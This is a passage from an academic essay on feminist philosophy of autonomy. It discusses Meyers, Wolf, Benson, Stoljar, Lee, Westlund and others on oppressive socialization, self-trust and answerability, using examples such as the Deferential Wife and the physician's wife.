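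These reasons may not justify the ranking. If autonomy requires all three groups of skills, the determined man who hates his career has a serious problem too, since he is efficiently pursuing something he doesn't want. Meyers accepts that poor self-knowledge reduces men's autonomy, and she doesn't recommend raising girls as boys. Charles also points out that Meyers's discussion seems to assume a privileged household, where the mother stays at home and raises her daughter to do the same. A girl who has to look after her siblings and earn money at fifteen may get plenty of practice at making decisions.

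Training in receptivity may weaken self-discovery, the skill Meyers expects it to strengthen. A girl praised for noticing what other people need may become good at reading them but remain poor at reading herself. The Deferential Wife presumably knows her husband's tastes in detail, but she seldom forms any of her own. The competency theory therefore seems more useful for examining one person's abilities than for predicting what women in general will lack.

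### Daily decisions and whole lives

Meyers distinguishes episodic autonomy from programmatic autonomy. People exercise episodic autonomy when they work out what they really want to do in a particular situation and do it. Programmatic autonomy concerns how they want to live. In Charles's illustration, Jill exercises episodic autonomy if she decides not to eat meat tonight, and programmatic autonomy if she decides to become a vegetarian. Decisions about marriage, children and careers are also programmatic.

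A woman might marry at twenty because everyone she knows does. She manages the family's money well, replaces a doctor who doesn't listen to her, and accepts an invitation only after asking herself whether she would enjoy the evening. But she has never asked whether she wants a husband and children, because it hasn't occurred to her that she might not. On Meyers's account, she has a good deal of episodic autonomy and very little programmatic autonomy.

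Meyers argues that even many good small decisions don't necessarily add up to an autonomous life, because someone can be satisfied with each thing she does and yet reject her life when she sees it as a whole. A woman may enjoy almost every evening she agrees to and realize at fifty that she would rather have been a marine biologist. Meyers also describes the reverse case, a clinically insane artist who controls little of his everyday life but has a "thread" of autonomy in his art.

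However, the married woman's case does not yet show damage to a skill. If a friend's divorce leads her to ask what she wants from her own life and she soon works it out, she already had the ability and lacked only an occasion to use it. If she still cannot take the question seriously, her upbringing probably did impair her ability to imagine another life. An observer might be unable to tell these two conditions apart for thirty years.

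Many men also fail to examine their lives as a whole. A farmer's son who takes over the farm without considering anything else has examined his life no more than the woman who married at twenty. Meyers can accept this because she treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so someone with an unexamined life plan can still have some autonomy. But on her theory, the woman's case is then distinctive only in how many girls may be in her position and how narrow a range of lives they learn to consider.

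Charles objects that the theory still favors self-control, unity and reason over emotion, which are traditionally masculine ideals, because it requires people to reflect on their desires, act in line with them and give their lives an overall direction. Meyers does say that a fractured personality cannot sustain reasons for action, and that an "integrated personality" is the goal of the competency. But she understands integration loosely, as an overall coherence that leaves room for very different behavior in different situations. A commitment to a person can also serve as a life plan, so a mother who organizes her life around her children can qualify as autonomous. Charles's objection is stronger in the case of someone who happily takes life as it comes, since Meyers has to rank her as less autonomous than a planner.

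### Education about genital cutting

Tietjens Meyers (2000), in *Feminism and Women's Autonomy*, applies these ideas to female genital cutting, which includes initiation rites in some African and Asian cultures and surgery in Western countries to "correct" ambiguous genitalia. She argues that many women exercise effective agency, some by accommodating the practice and others by resisting it, and that those who resist are not necessarily more autonomous. Some women conclude that marriage and children, or the cohesion of their culture, matter more to them than bodily integrity. Meyers thinks we agree far too little about values to show that no such woman ever complies autonomously.

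She then looks at education programs that, in her view, increased women's autonomy by training particular skills:

- One invited women to explore their feelings about their sexuality and to take their own experience seriously, which is practice in introspection.
- Another asked them to empathize with women who had developed infections and with the families of women and girls who had died.
- Another asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to different cultures.

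The exercise about religion shows how this training can work. A woman who believes that her faith requires cutting may never have separated her faith from her local customs. If she imagines the life of a devout woman whose community doesn't practice cutting, she can ask whether the requirement comes from her faith or from local custom. She can ask this without rejecting her religion or her neighbors. Meyers calls the result "autonomy-within-culture" and contrasts it with programs that would alienate women from their culture. She thinks that such alienation would itself disable their autonomy.

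The exercise in empathy is harder to classify. Infection and death are real risks, and a woman who has never thought about them vividly is in a poor position to decide. But the exercise also pushes her toward one answer. If the aim were only to train her skills, it would make sense to also have her imagine an uncut girl whom nobody in the village will marry. Meyers's theory also implies that a program can succeed even if some women complete it and still support cutting. If fewer girls were cut, that would be good for other reasons, but it would not by itself show that anyone had become more autonomous. When the girl is a child, her mother's autonomy doesn't settle whether cutting her is permissible.

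The case also led Meyers to qualify her earlier theory. In 2000 she warned that neutral accounts should not overlook the possibility that a "well-integrated and smoothly functioning self" might need drastic overhaul. This seems to describe Benson's student, who plans carefully, sticks to her goals, and has a coherent personality built around a standard of beauty she accepts. The Stanford entry notes that a false stereotype might pass Meyers's test, because a woman could arrive at it by exercising autonomy competency.

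Meyers could reply that the student has never used her imagination on this part of her life. The student might picture a year without the beauty routine and notice how she feels about it. If panic stops her at once, one of the skills she needs for choice is probably impaired. If she can consider that year with curiosity and still prefers the routine, Meyers would have to either call that preference autonomous or judge the norm itself.

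### Whether self-respect breaks neutrality

Meyers also thinks that autonomy competency requires self-respect, at least partly because a woman who thinks her feelings are worthless has little motive to consult them. Benson took this requirement to show that Meyers's theory has "weak normative substance" and is therefore not neutral.

Meyers answers him in the 2014 chapter by distinguishing theories of autonomy that use values to prescribe what people should choose or avoid from those that use values to describe how autonomous people choose. She says her own theory does only the latter. Its skills embody values such as resourcefulness, self-esteem and resilience, but it prescribes no particular choice. Even rational choice theory, often regarded as a model of neutrality, includes consistency as a value. Meyers compares her view to the experimental method, which requires accurate data and repeatable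 results but doesn't dictate what experiments will find. She adds that people can absorb these values in childhood and show them in how they choose without ever adopting them as goals.

The reply works for most of the skills. A resourceful person can become a nun, a soldier or a housewife. Self-respect is different, because some commitments seem incompatible with it. Someone who appreciates her own worth will find it hard to accept the principle that her interests count for nothing. A requirement on how she chooses may therefore rule out some choices in practice.

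How much the self-respect requirement excludes depends on what Meyers means by self-respect. Lee describes two views that Meyers distinguished in 1995. On the psychological view, a person respects herself if she lives up to her own standard of what is worthy of her, whatever that standard is. On the moral view, she has to maintain her dignity and moral conduct. Requiring the psychological kind would keep Meyers's theory fairly neutral, but the Deferential Wife could have plenty of it, since she is proud of serving her family well. Requiring the moral kind would probably rule out the Wife's attitude to herself, but only by building a moral standard into autonomy. In the 1995 essay, Meyers denied that a violent husband was truly self-respecting, partly because his role was immoral. If her theory of autonomy requires self-respect in that sense, Benson is right that it isn't neutral.

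### JoJo and the ability to recognize reasons

A person could have most of Meyers's skills and use them to serve monstrous values. Susan Wolf invented JoJo, the son of an evil and sadistic tyrant, to illustrate this kind of problem. JoJo's upbringing taught him to respect his father's values and imitate his desires, and he has thoroughly absorbed them. He does what he wants and approves of his own desires. Wolf argues that he is neither free nor morally responsible, because his childhood destroyed his capacity to distinguish right from wrong.

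Philosophers call the missing capacity normative competence. For Wolf, it is the ability to recognize objective moral reasons. She does not require people to act on those reasons, so a tyrant who knows that torture is wrong and orders it anyway is still competent. A requirement of normative competence therefore need not rule out any particular preference. As Benson later emphasized, competent people can choose what is unreasonable or value what is bad.

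The idea might help explain the effects of an oppressive upbringing. JoJo cannot see that his victims' interests count against what he does, and the Wife may be unable to see that her own interests count. Her skill at reflecting on her life would then be of little use, because she would fail to count her own interests each time.

But JoJo is a much better example of someone who isn't responsible than of someone who isn't autonomous. It may be unfair to blame him for the character his father gave him. Yet when he orders a cruelty, he acts on his own values, for reasons he accepts, and nobody directs him. We can excuse him and still think that he runs his own life. The Stanford entry raises this objection against normative competence accounts generally, and says that Benson revised his early view because he wanted to keep responsibility and autonomy apart. The difference between the two is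 clearer in the case of the Wife. Nobody is trying to decide whether to punish her, so we would need a further argument to get from a theory about when blame is fair to a conclusion about whether she governs herself.

### Whose standards count

Benson's early theory, from 1990, defines normative competence as the ability to recognize applicable standards, appreciate them, and apply them well when evaluating possible actions. These standards belong to the people and institutions with whom someone has concrete connections, such as her friends, family, workplace and neighborhood, so the theory does not depend on Wolf's claim about objective morality. Benson thought that free action reveals who we are to others as well as to ourselves, so he defined it by standards that other people might use to assess us.

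Benson's theory of normative competence faces a difficulty because the people whose standards are used to judge competence may hold oppressive ones. The student in Benson's example knows what the fashion industry and her classmates find attractive, understands why it matters to them, and applies their standard to herself in detail. By that standard she is highly competent. To say that she lacks normative competence, we would have to judge her by some other standard, and Benson's theory does not explain where it would come from.

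Benson saw part of this problem himself. He wrote that if many of the norms around a woman deny her dignity, free agency may be "a self-destructive goal" for her, because becoming competent means mastering norms that demean her. He suggested that members of marginalized groups create alternative norms together, for example through consciousness-raising, in which women compare their experiences and look for shared causes.

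Such groups can help. A student who hears twenty other women describe the same shame about their bodies may stop seeing hers as a private failing. But the theory still has to explain why she should judge herself by the group's norms and not by those of her old friends, since she has concrete connections with both. If the group's norms have priority because they are truer or fairer, we need a standard that doesn't depend on her connections, as Wolf claimed. If they have no priority, the student has gained a second standard, and she could be competent by either.

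### Stoljar's stronger requirement

Stoljar holds that the women Luker studied had internalized false norms and could not see that they were false. On Lee's reading, Stoljar thinks normative competence requires true beliefs as well as the ability to reflect critically. By this standard, the student would lack normative competence even if everyone she knew shared her standard of beauty.

It is less clear how much influence a false norm must have before a woman loses autonomy. In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Meyers points out that Stoljar sometimes speaks of preferences that oppressive norms "influenced" and sometimes of women whom such norms "overly influenced". The second phrase could refer to how often a woman complies, how much harm the norm does, or how far conformity is her motive. A woman who agrees to have her genital opening sewn partly closed again after childbirth may comply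 with few other feminine norms, but this one seriously harms her. A woman who stays at home with her children mainly because she enjoys their company complies every day, but perhaps not in order to conform. Someone who cares about motive would worry about her much less than someone who counts acts of compliance.

Holding a false belief is also different from being unable to correct it. Suppose two women believe that mothers are worthier than other women, and each has a childless aunt who is generous, funny and content. One gets to know her aunt and begins to doubt the belief. The other decides that her aunt must be secretly miserable. Only the second woman's response suggests that the norm is blocking her judgment, so Stoljar's argument is much more convincing about her than about the first.

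If normative competence means the ability to revise a belief in light of such evidence, it is quite close to one of Meyers's reasoning skills, and we can test for it in individual cases. This definition avoids treating everyone who has absorbed a false norm as unable to recognize that it is false, though we would still need some view about which evidence should change a person's mind, so the dispute over standards remains. If competence instead requires that a person already have true beliefs about the norms she lives by, Stoljar's account counts far more people as lacking it, including some who are not oppressed.

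### Lee's macho male

Lee develops this last point into an objection. Her main example is the "unregenerate macho male", whom she takes from Meyers's 1995 essay. His society expects him to overpower his wife, and in some cases to beat her to remind her of her place, and he respects himself for doing so. He accepts false norms about men and women and doesn't see that his conduct is cruel. On Stoljar's account, he therefore lacks normative competence, and so lacks autonomy just as Luker's women do. Lee finds it implausible that he and they are equally non-autonomous.

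She explains the difference by their social standing, which affects what each can do regardless of how clearly each can think. She draws on three philosophers:

- Katharine Jenkins argues that belonging to a social category can itself wrong someone. Where the law does not recognize rape within marriage, being a wife means not being entitled to control sexual access to one's body, even if one's own husband never takes advantage of this.
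- Rebekah Johnston criticizes theories that locate the threat to autonomy mainly in psychological damage to the oppressed. She thinks it lies in what society allows other people to do to them.
- Serene Khader holds that the preferences of oppressed people sometimes help to perpetuate their own deprivation. The macho male's preferences perpetuate his wife's.

Lee's most concrete argument compares what people lose by disobeying a norm. If a woman uses contraception, people may conclude that she is sleeping around, which could damage her chances of marriage. If the macho male stops beating his wife, his friends may think him soft, but he will usually lose much less. Lee concludes that he is "comparatively less nonautonomous" and that we may hold him more liable for what he does. Wolf's theory might partly excuse both of them, since neither chose the values of their society. Lee replies that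 the man had more freedom to act otherwise and misused it, whereas holding the woman liable in the same way would risk blaming a victim.

Lee anticipates the objection that many people are oppressors in one respect and oppressed in another, such as a violent husband who suffers racism. She replies that these mixed cases do not undermine the comparison in clearer ones, and that a person's autonomy can vary from one setting to another. Others might object that she is guessing at women's psychology or dismissing their own sense that they are autonomous. She answers that her comparison depends on women's social position, so she does not need to assume that any particular woman has internalized anything.

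Lee is surely right that the two are in very different positions, but this doesn't refute Stoljar. Stoljar claims that preferences formed under false norms are not autonomous, which concerns local autonomy, while Lee says she is interested in what makes someone an autonomous person overall. A man could have little autonomy in his desire to dominate his wife and yet have much more control over his life than she has over hers. Stoljar could agree with this, provided she treats normative competence as one requirement among several and not as a complete measure of a person's autonomy.

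The argument from liability is also weaker than it looks. We normally expect more of people who would lose little by doing the right thing, and this alone would justify blaming the husband more than a woman who risks losing her chance to marry. We don't need to compare how autonomous they are. Lee considers separating liability from autonomy, but objects that this would make the analysis of the husband's social role less rich. But a theory of blame can directly account for his power and how little he would lose.

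Her objection is stronger against the idea that false norms explain what is special about oppressed people's choices. The macho male and his wife may have learned the same false view of marriage from the same village, even though it benefits him and harms her. Lee explains this difference well, but her account does not explain the Deferential Wife as Garnett describes her, with decent alternatives and a husband who would not punish her for refusing. This wife would lose little by disobeying, so the consequences of disobedience cannot be what keeps her from governing herself.

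## Self-worth, self-trust and answering for one's own choices

A wife who could safely disobey her husband might still obey him because she doesn't think her own judgment counts. She might reason very well, comparing two cities and correctly seeing that one would suit her better, yet give that conclusion no weight. In 1994 Benson, revising his theory of normative competence, argued that such a person lacks autonomy however well she reflects.

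### The physician's wife

Benson gives the example of an excitable, imaginative and passionate woman who tends to have emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician whom she trusts, regards her temperament as a sign of psychological instability, thinks she is hysterical, and treats her as if she were crazy. She comes to share his opinion, feels helpless and disoriented, and loses her confidence and her sense of her own worth.

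She has good reasons to believe her husband. He knows her well, he has medical training, and other doctors think as he does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Benson's remark that she relies on reasons "valued by a scientific establishment which is socially validated and which she trusts". A patient who accepts a diagnosis of anemia does much the same. Her belief about her mind is false, but she would need to know more medicine than he does to find that out.

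In the simpler case of the 1944 film *Gaslight*, a husband secretly manipulates his wife until she thinks she is losing her mind. She would object at once if she discovered his tricks, so Christman's historical test can explain why her loss of confidence threatens her autonomy. Benson's physician uses no tricks. When his wife reviews how she came to distrust herself, she remembers her outbursts, her husband's concern, and his explanation of what such outbursts mean. She can describe this history, nobody has drugged her, and her beliefs are consistent. She finds nothing to resist because, as far as she can tell, a doctor noticed an illness and told her the truth.

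Christman could point out that this woman is distressed and that, on his account, emotional stress can inhibit reflection. But much of her distress results from accepting the diagnosis, so that distress doesn't explain why she accepted it. Benson also describes her critical faculties as intact.

On Benson's view, the physician's wife has lost the sense of being worthy to act. A person has this sense if she regards herself as competent to answer for her conduct in light of the demands she thinks others might appropriately make of her. Suppose the wife thinks her sister is too ill to travel and should stay another week. A few years ago, she would have given her reasons to anyone who disagreed. She has the same reasons now, but she regards them as possible symptoms and thinks her husband is the person to ask.

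This is different from ordinary low self-esteem. A painter may think all his pictures are failures and still readily explain why he painted them as he did. The physician's wife might have a higher opinion of her talents than the painter has of his, but she no longer believes her explanations deserve to be taken seriously.

Bagnoli (2023), in *Normative Isolation*, also thinks a victim of gaslighting can acquiesce rationally. She describes gaslighting as a form of domination that distorts the practice of justification, isolates its victims and deprives them of their self-respect. Benson's example suggests that a husband who means well could do similar damage. If he takes each of his wife's objections as further evidence of hysteria, she can't correct him by objecting.

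Benson's account has more trouble with accurate self-doubt. Suppose another woman really does have episodes of mania in which she gives away her savings. When she feels one coming on, she hands her bank card to her husband. She doesn't think she is competent to answer for what she does in these episodes, yet handing over the card seems like a good example of self-government. Benson could say that she is autonomous when she makes the arrangement but not during the episode. That is reasonable, but it leaves out the fact that, of the two women, only the physician's wife is wrong about herself.

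### When self-trust is justified

Trudy Govier argued in 1993 that reflection itself depends on self-trust. She drew on the experiences of victims of rape and incest, who tended to blame and devalue themselves and feel less competent afterwards. Govier thought that a person needs "a sense of one's own basic competence and worth" to rely on her own judgment, and that she must be able to keep it when others criticize her. A woman without it might conclude that a colleague's jokes are hostile, then drop that conclusion when he calls her oversensitive, without checking whether he is right.

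Procedural theorists can accept Govier's account, because she thinks self-distrust damages autonomy by damaging reflection. Benson makes the stronger claim that the physician's wife would lack autonomy even if she reflected as well as ever.

Carolyn McLeod, whose 2002 book concentrates on medical settings, describes a patient called Anna who miscarried at six weeks. Afterwards Anna was in emotional turmoil and felt incompetent to put her feelings into words. McLeod thinks this was partly because other people had little sympathy for her grief. Many people don't think the death of a fetus is something to grieve over, and they tell women that it was "a blessing in disguise" or that they could have lost a baby instead. Such remarks may be kindly meant, but they don't help a woman understand what she feels, and they suggest that she shouldn't feel it.

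This could affect Anna's later choices. If she had to decide whether to try for another pregnancy soon, she would need to consult the feelings she had learned to distrust. She might instead do what her partner or doctor seemed to prefer.

McLeod defines self-trust as an "attitude of optimism about our own competence and moral integrity". Unlike Govier, she makes it an explicitly moral requirement, because she thinks acting autonomously includes trying to meet one's responsibilities to oneself. She also requires that the trust be justified, which it isn't if a person overestimates her competence. Distrust is unjustified if she underestimates it, as Anna may have done.

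The requirement distinguishes the physician's wife from the woman with mania, but only if "justified" means more than "supported by the person's evidence". The physician's wife has plenty of evidence that she is unstable, but her self-distrust is unjustified because she is in fact competent. The other woman's self-distrust is accurate. Both may lack autonomy in the area concerned because neither trusts herself. The physician's wife needs help recovering her confidence, while the woman with mania needs treatment and a safe place for her bank card.

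The same requirement is less attractive when people trust themselves too much. Suppose a man stops taking his blood pressure tablets because he is sure he can feel when his pressure is high. McLeod's account implies that he lacks the self-trust that autonomy requires, although he is doing what he thinks best and would defend it to anyone. One could say instead that he governs himself badly. His mistake about his abilities may be a good reason to argue with him, but it is a weaker reason to think that someone or something else governs him.

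Neither Govier's nor McLeod's account fits the Deferential Wife very well. She probably trusts herself to pick a good city to live in, but gives her own preference little weight. Benson's account seems closer, since someone who treats her own wishes as insignificant may not regard herself as worthy to direct her own conduct. But the Deferential Wife is also proud of how well she serves her family. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund (2011) observes that such a woman lacks self-worth in one intuitive sense and has it in another, since her self-worth depends on her deference.

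### Westlund's alternative

Andrea Westlund's test for autonomy concerns how a person responds to criticism, so she does not have to decide how much self-worth the Wife has. In her doctoral dissertation, *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2001), she argued that extreme deference undermines "responsibility for self" and makes it harder to have fully reciprocal relationships. In papers of 2003 and 2009, she developed this into a theory of autonomy, on which a person governs herself only if she is disposed to hold herself answerable to "external critical perspectives" for the commitments that guide her actions.

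The critics may be real or imagined. A person need not have examined all her commitments in advance, and she doesn't owe an explanation to everyone who demands one. But if somebody raises a legitimate question about what she is doing, she feels that she should answer it.

Westlund developed this view partly in reply to Michael Bratman, who holds that a person's long-term policies about her own desires can speak for her because they help organize her life over time. An exercise regime that someone adopts because she is depressed about her weight might organize her days for years, but Westlund thinks we would still be inclined to say that the depression is speaking. A policy of deferring to one's husband can organize a life just as thoroughly, and Westlund imagines the response, "That's so-and-so speaking, not you!"

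Westlund calls deference "deep" when a person has no basis for deferring that isn't itself deferential. If a friend asks a deeply deferential wife why she is moving to Denver, she says that her husband wants to go. If the friend asks why his wishes should settle the matter, she says that he believes a wife should follow her husband. However long the friend keeps asking, she only reports her husband's views, as if the questions were for him. Wieland similarly observes in *The Abnegated Self* that self-abnegating people can give reasons for what they do, but that the reasons are someone else's.

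The Deferential Wife probably fails this test, because she seldom forms values of her own and would have little to answer with. But she does have a reply to the women's movement, that a woman's proper role is to serve her family. Whether this makes her answerable depends on how she would respond if a critic asked why that should be a woman's role and not a man's. If she took the question seriously and tried to answer it, her deference would not be deep, and Westlund would have to call her autonomous. If she could only repeat what her husband or mother had told her, she would fail. Hill's description doesn't settle which she would do, though it makes the second more likely.

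### Two women with the same faith

Westlund warns against assuming that women who accept subordination are psychologically alike. She imagines two religious fundamentalists who accept a subordinate position at home and in society. One is prepared to consider other people's criticisms and respond to them, even if they never convince her, and the other is not.

Suppose a cousin asks Leila and Nadia why they won't travel without their husbands' permission. Both say that their religion forbids it, and the cousin replies that some scholars of the religion disagree. Leila asks what these scholars say, thinks about it for a few days, and reports that the stricter reading still seems right to her. Nadia repeats that it is forbidden and tells her cousin to take it up with her husband. On Westlund's theory, Leila can be autonomous in her obedience but Nadia can't, even if they go on to live in the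 same way.

This verdict should please those who dislike theories that dismiss devout women. Daventry quotes Christman's view that if a woman accepts subservience out of "sincere and reflective religious devotion", denying her autonomy is tantamount to silencing her. Westlund's theory gives full weight to what Leila has to say. Some real women seem to resemble her. Herr's *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* discusses participants in Egypt's Women's Mosque Movement, who defend nonliberal religious values and work hard to live by them. Their public defense of these values makes it hard to describe them as merely repeating what men have told them, though defending one's values is not quite the same as being open to criticism of them.

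It is less clear why Leila's openness should make her more self-governing than Nadia. *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy* (Benson 2011) comments on Westlund's theory and was part of a symposium that also included Stoljar, Christman and James Rocha. Stoljar points out that both women regard their faith as essential to who they are, so Leila's commitments are no more authentic than Nadia's. Westlund largely accepted this. She had sometimes presented answerability as an account of what makes a desire a person's own, but she now agreed that autonomy and authenticity do not always go together.

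Christman suggested treating answerability as a competence instead, the ability to sort through one's reasons for holding one's values. But he thought other people would then matter only as a means. A cleverly programmed machine could ask the right questions, and a person who answered them would have thought her commitments through just as well. If Westlund insisted on real human relationships for their own sake, Christman argued, she would be relying on an ideal of social life that reasonable people reject.

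Westlund replied that sorting through reasons isn't enough. A deeply deferential woman may be good at it, and could write an excellent defense of her marriage if her husband asked for one, yet feel no need to find out whether the defense was sound. An answerable person feels that she owes a response to those who can legitimately ask for one, and Westlund thinks this is already a relation to other people. The reply explains why the idea of another person belongs in her theory, but it doesn't show that anyone needs actual relationships to be autonomous, since Westlund allows that a person's critics may be imaginary.

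### Being entitled to answer

Benson and Catriona Mackenzie also connect autonomy with answering for oneself, but they require people to see themselves as entitled to do so. In 2005, Benson held that autonomous people claim the authority to speak for themselves and regard themselves as worthy of it. Mackenzie wrote in 2008 that a self-governing person has "normative authority" over her decisions and must see herself as "able, and authorized, to speak for herself". Mackenzie thinks a person can sustain this attitude only if other people recognize her. She later made self-authorization one of three dimensions of autonomy.

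To see how these theories differ from Westlund's, suppose a junior nurse believes that people in her position aren't entitled to defend their decisions. But when a colleague questions how she treated a patient, she can't dismiss what he said. She works out whether he was right, and if he was, she changes what she does. She holds herself answerable, so Westlund can count her as autonomous, but she seems to fall short of what Benson and Mackenzie require. Conversely, as Benson pointed out in 2011, people can think themselves competent and worthy to answer for their choices without being disposed to do so. A company director might feel entitled to explain all his decisions but never feel that he owes anyone an explanation.

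The nurse's case favors Westlund, because the nurse seems to direct her own work quite well despite her opinion of her rank. Westlund admits such people can look paradoxical, but she thinks human psychology is too complicated for answerability to depend on any specific belief about oneself. She says answerability is itself a form of self-respect, whereas Benson thinks a person needs some confidence in her competence and worth before she can be answerable. There must be a limit to how much the nurse can doubt herself and remain autonomous. If she began to dismiss every conclusion she reached because it was only hers, she would be much like the physician's wife, and Westlund agrees that a severe lack of confidence can undermine autonomy.

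Mackenzie's point about recognition helps explain how the physician's wife got into this condition. If her husband and his colleagues treat her reasons as symptoms, she has nobody who treats what she says as an answer. In a later paper, *Relational Autonomy and Practical Authority*, Westlund makes the related claim that powers such as consenting and refusing depend partly on other people recognizing one's equal basic authority to use them. A patient who says no to a sedative is therefore unable to refuse it if the staff record her answer as agitation.

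But Mackenzie may go too far in saying that such attitudes can survive only in relations of recognition. Some political prisoners still regard themselves as entitled to speak when everyone around them denies it. Mackenzie could say that they rely on recognition from earlier in their lives or from supporters elsewhere. That is probably often true, but if such recognition counts, the requirement is much easier to meet, and a wife who had a loving childhood might meet it too.

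### The confident defender

Benson's example of the student who feels bad about her looks is a problem for his later theory. She accepts the fashion industry's standards and can explain how she tries to meet them, so she may well regard herself as competent to answer for her conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stoljar argued in 2000 that the student may be trying to raise her sense of worth because she believes these norms apply to her. Benson's theory therefore explains the case of the physician's wife much better than the student's.

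Many people who have embraced an oppressive norm are confident enough to defend it. Rocha's commentary gives the example of Clayton Bigsby, a blind white supremacist in a Dave Chappelle comedy sketch who has written many books defending his views and doesn't know that he is black. Rocha thinks that even after learning the truth, Bigsby could go on defending white supremacy, and that Westlund would therefore have to call him autonomous. It seems strange to Rocha to call someone autonomous when his values undermine his self-respect. He adds that if such people are autonomous, it is very hard to describe the harm that racism and sexism have done to them, because they don't feel harmed.

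Westlund denies that Bigsby would pass her test, because he is unable to consider that he might be wrong and so is in the grip of his values. A person who holds herself answerable needs the humility to be open to the possibility that she can't ultimately defend some of her commitments. Westlund also thinks that oppression may destroy this openness more often than her critics suppose, so her theory can describe some of the harm that worries Rocha.

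This makes the test stricter than it first appeared. Besides winning arguments with her cousin, Leila must be open to finding that she can't defend her view of women. The same standard applies to her cousin. A feminist who is certain that women are men's equals, and who can't seriously imagine losing that argument, seems no more humble than Bigsby, yet few people would conclude that she doesn't govern herself. Westlund could say that the feminist need only be willing to hear objections and respond to them, without feeling any doubt. But then some confident and courteous defenders of women's subordination will also pass the test.

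Westlund accepts that a person can be autonomous in holding a commitment she got from an oppressive upbringing, even if that upbringing harmed her in other ways. In her view, if the person holds herself answerable for the commitment, it is subject to her own review. In her chapter *Answerability*, Stoljar objects that this may be enough for moral responsibility but isn't enough for autonomy. The objection has some force, because if someone gives an honest account of why she obeys her husband, we can hold her responsible for obeying and still wonder whether she is in charge of her life.

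### Nobody safe to answer to

A timid person may have trouble with these theories for the opposite reason. People learn to justify themselves partly through schooling, open debate and exposure to different points of view. In a commentary, Stoljar notes that where girls have no right to an education, they may never develop the disposition Westlund requires. Even those who develop it may rarely meet anyone who challenges them. Stoljar concludes that Westlund's standard may be harder for many oppressed people to meet than the demand for reflection it was supposed to relax.

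Westlund answers that a person can have a disposition without ever exercising it. A woman who would respond to criticism differs from one who wouldn't, even if nobody ever criticizes either of them. Westlund adds that most of us have some deep values that nobody has ever questioned, and we don't usually think this makes us less autonomous. She also believes that most cultures are varied enough to offer at least some opportunities for criticism. These replies deal fairly well with the case of the unchallenged woman, but less well with that of the girl who never learned to answer questions. That girl may lack the disposition, and on Westlund's theory she then lacks autonomy, although the fault lies with those who kept her out of school.

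Fear can create a different problem by hiding a disposition that a person already has. Webster (2021), in *Socially Embedded Agency*, describes Jane, an Asian woman who is willing to do data entry for her colleagues although it isn't part of her job. Jane notices that some of them, including junior ones, are getting promotions and training that she isn't, and comes to believe that this may have something to do with her being an Asian woman. She still decides not to apply for a leadership position or speak to her boss, because she would rather seem helpful than bothersome. Webster points out that people in marginalized groups often have to weigh speaking out against the risk of being seen as angry or hostile.

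Webster argues only that Jane exercises a kind of agency weaker than autonomy, by negotiating between conflicting social norms. Still, we can infer very little from Jane's silence at work about whether she holds herself answerable. She has criticized her own conduct quite sharply in her own mind, and she might explain it frankly to a friend. If her boss asked whether she was happy with her duties, she would probably say yes and reveal none of this.

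Whether a frightened person counts as autonomous therefore depends on how much the fear has damaged her self-worth and self-trust. A wife who knows what she thinks but doesn't dare tell her husband can still meet Westlund's condition, since she can answer imagined critics. She can also meet Benson's if she believes she is entitled to speak and only expects to suffer for it. But after years without anyone who takes her seriously, she may stop believing this, as Anna stopped trusting her grasp of her own feelings. On Mackenzie's view in particular, the lack of a safe listener can then reduce her autonomy as well as her chance to show it. Someone who questions her and finds her silent or evasive can't easily tell whether this has happened.

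### Whether answerability is neutral

Westlund presents her account as formal, or content-neutral, but Benson doubts that it is. He argues that holding oneself answerable means applying a standard to oneself, and people disagree about whether they should meet such standards. A person also needs some idea of which challenges are legitimate, and people disagree about that too. He also thinks a person can hold herself answerable only if she regards herself as sufficiently competent and worthy to answer. He concludes that Westlund's theory is weakly substantive, like his own.

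Benson doesn't regard this as a defect. He denies that weak substantive theories must be perfectionist, that is, that they must build a particular ideal of the good life into autonomy. Under his own self-worth requirement, people can be autonomous even if their idea of their worth is not liberal or egalitarian, and people can autonomously choose to enter relationships that are far from ideal.

Westlund replies that people can be answerable without endorsing answerability as an ideal. Other neutral theories, such as those that define autonomy by reflective endorsement, likewise don't require everyone to endorse their criterion as an ideal. She also leaves open which challenges are legitimate, so a person can believe she owes strangers no explanation and still be autonomous, provided she is willing to answer for that belief. But Westlund concedes that formal theories may all contain more substance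 than their defenders thought, and she doubts that there is a sharp line between them and weak substantive theories. She thinks it matters more to distinguish both from strong substantive theories.

Benson seems right that the theory contains a norm, but the norm excludes very little. A nun can answer for her vow of obedience, and a soldier can explain why he doesn't debate each order before following it. The theory mainly excludes deference that a person can defend only by deferring again. It is therefore neutral about what people want and whom they obey, but not about whether they can answer for their commitments.

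Westlund's account is also more permissive than Garnett's view, on which certain kinds of deference undermine autonomy because they put one person under another's rule. A wife who defends her deference thoughtfully and listens to her critics can count as autonomous on Westlund's account. But on Garnett's view, if she invites whichever guests her husband names, he still rules her, however well she can explain why she lets him.

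## Limits on what may be chosen and on the chooser's social position

Leila, who obeys her husband for religious reasons, can explain why and listens carefully to people who disagree. Some philosophers would still deny that she governs herself. Strong substantive theorists would object to the content of her choice if she has accepted a lower standing than her husband's. Marina Oshana's answer would depend on how much power he has over her.

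A woman can face one of these objections without the other. If Leila's husband died and left her enough to live on, nobody would be giving her orders, but she might still believe that women ought to obey, and a strong substantive theorist would object to her values. Another woman might despise the idea of obedience but have a husband who locks her in when he goes to work, and Oshana would object to her situation.

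### Respecting oneself as an equal

Hill thought the Deferential Wife fails to appreciate her equal rights. He was explaining what is morally wrong with servility, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats his diagnosis as a strong substantive account of autonomy. On this reading, the Wife lacks autonomy because she makes a special kind of moral mistake in failing to treat herself as a moral equal. *Toward An Expressivist View of Women’s Autonomy* (Martin 2024) also lists Hill among the strong substantivists.

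A moral mistake does not by itself show a lack of self-government. A man who cheats his business partner, for example, may be fully in charge of his life. A lack of self-government is easier to infer in the Wife's case because her mistake concerns whose wishes should decide what she does. If she governed herself, she would presumably give her own judgment some authority, and she seems to give it almost none.

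Her husband may also be wrong about their equality, if he believes that his wishes count for more than hers, but hardly anyone would say that this deprives him of autonomy. So the problem with the Wife's autonomy must have something to do with how little weight she gives to her own say, and not simply with her false belief about equality. This is close to Benson's view that a self-governing person regards herself as worthy to direct her conduct. Benson's theory explains the problem without ruling out any preference.

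### Babbitt on objective interests

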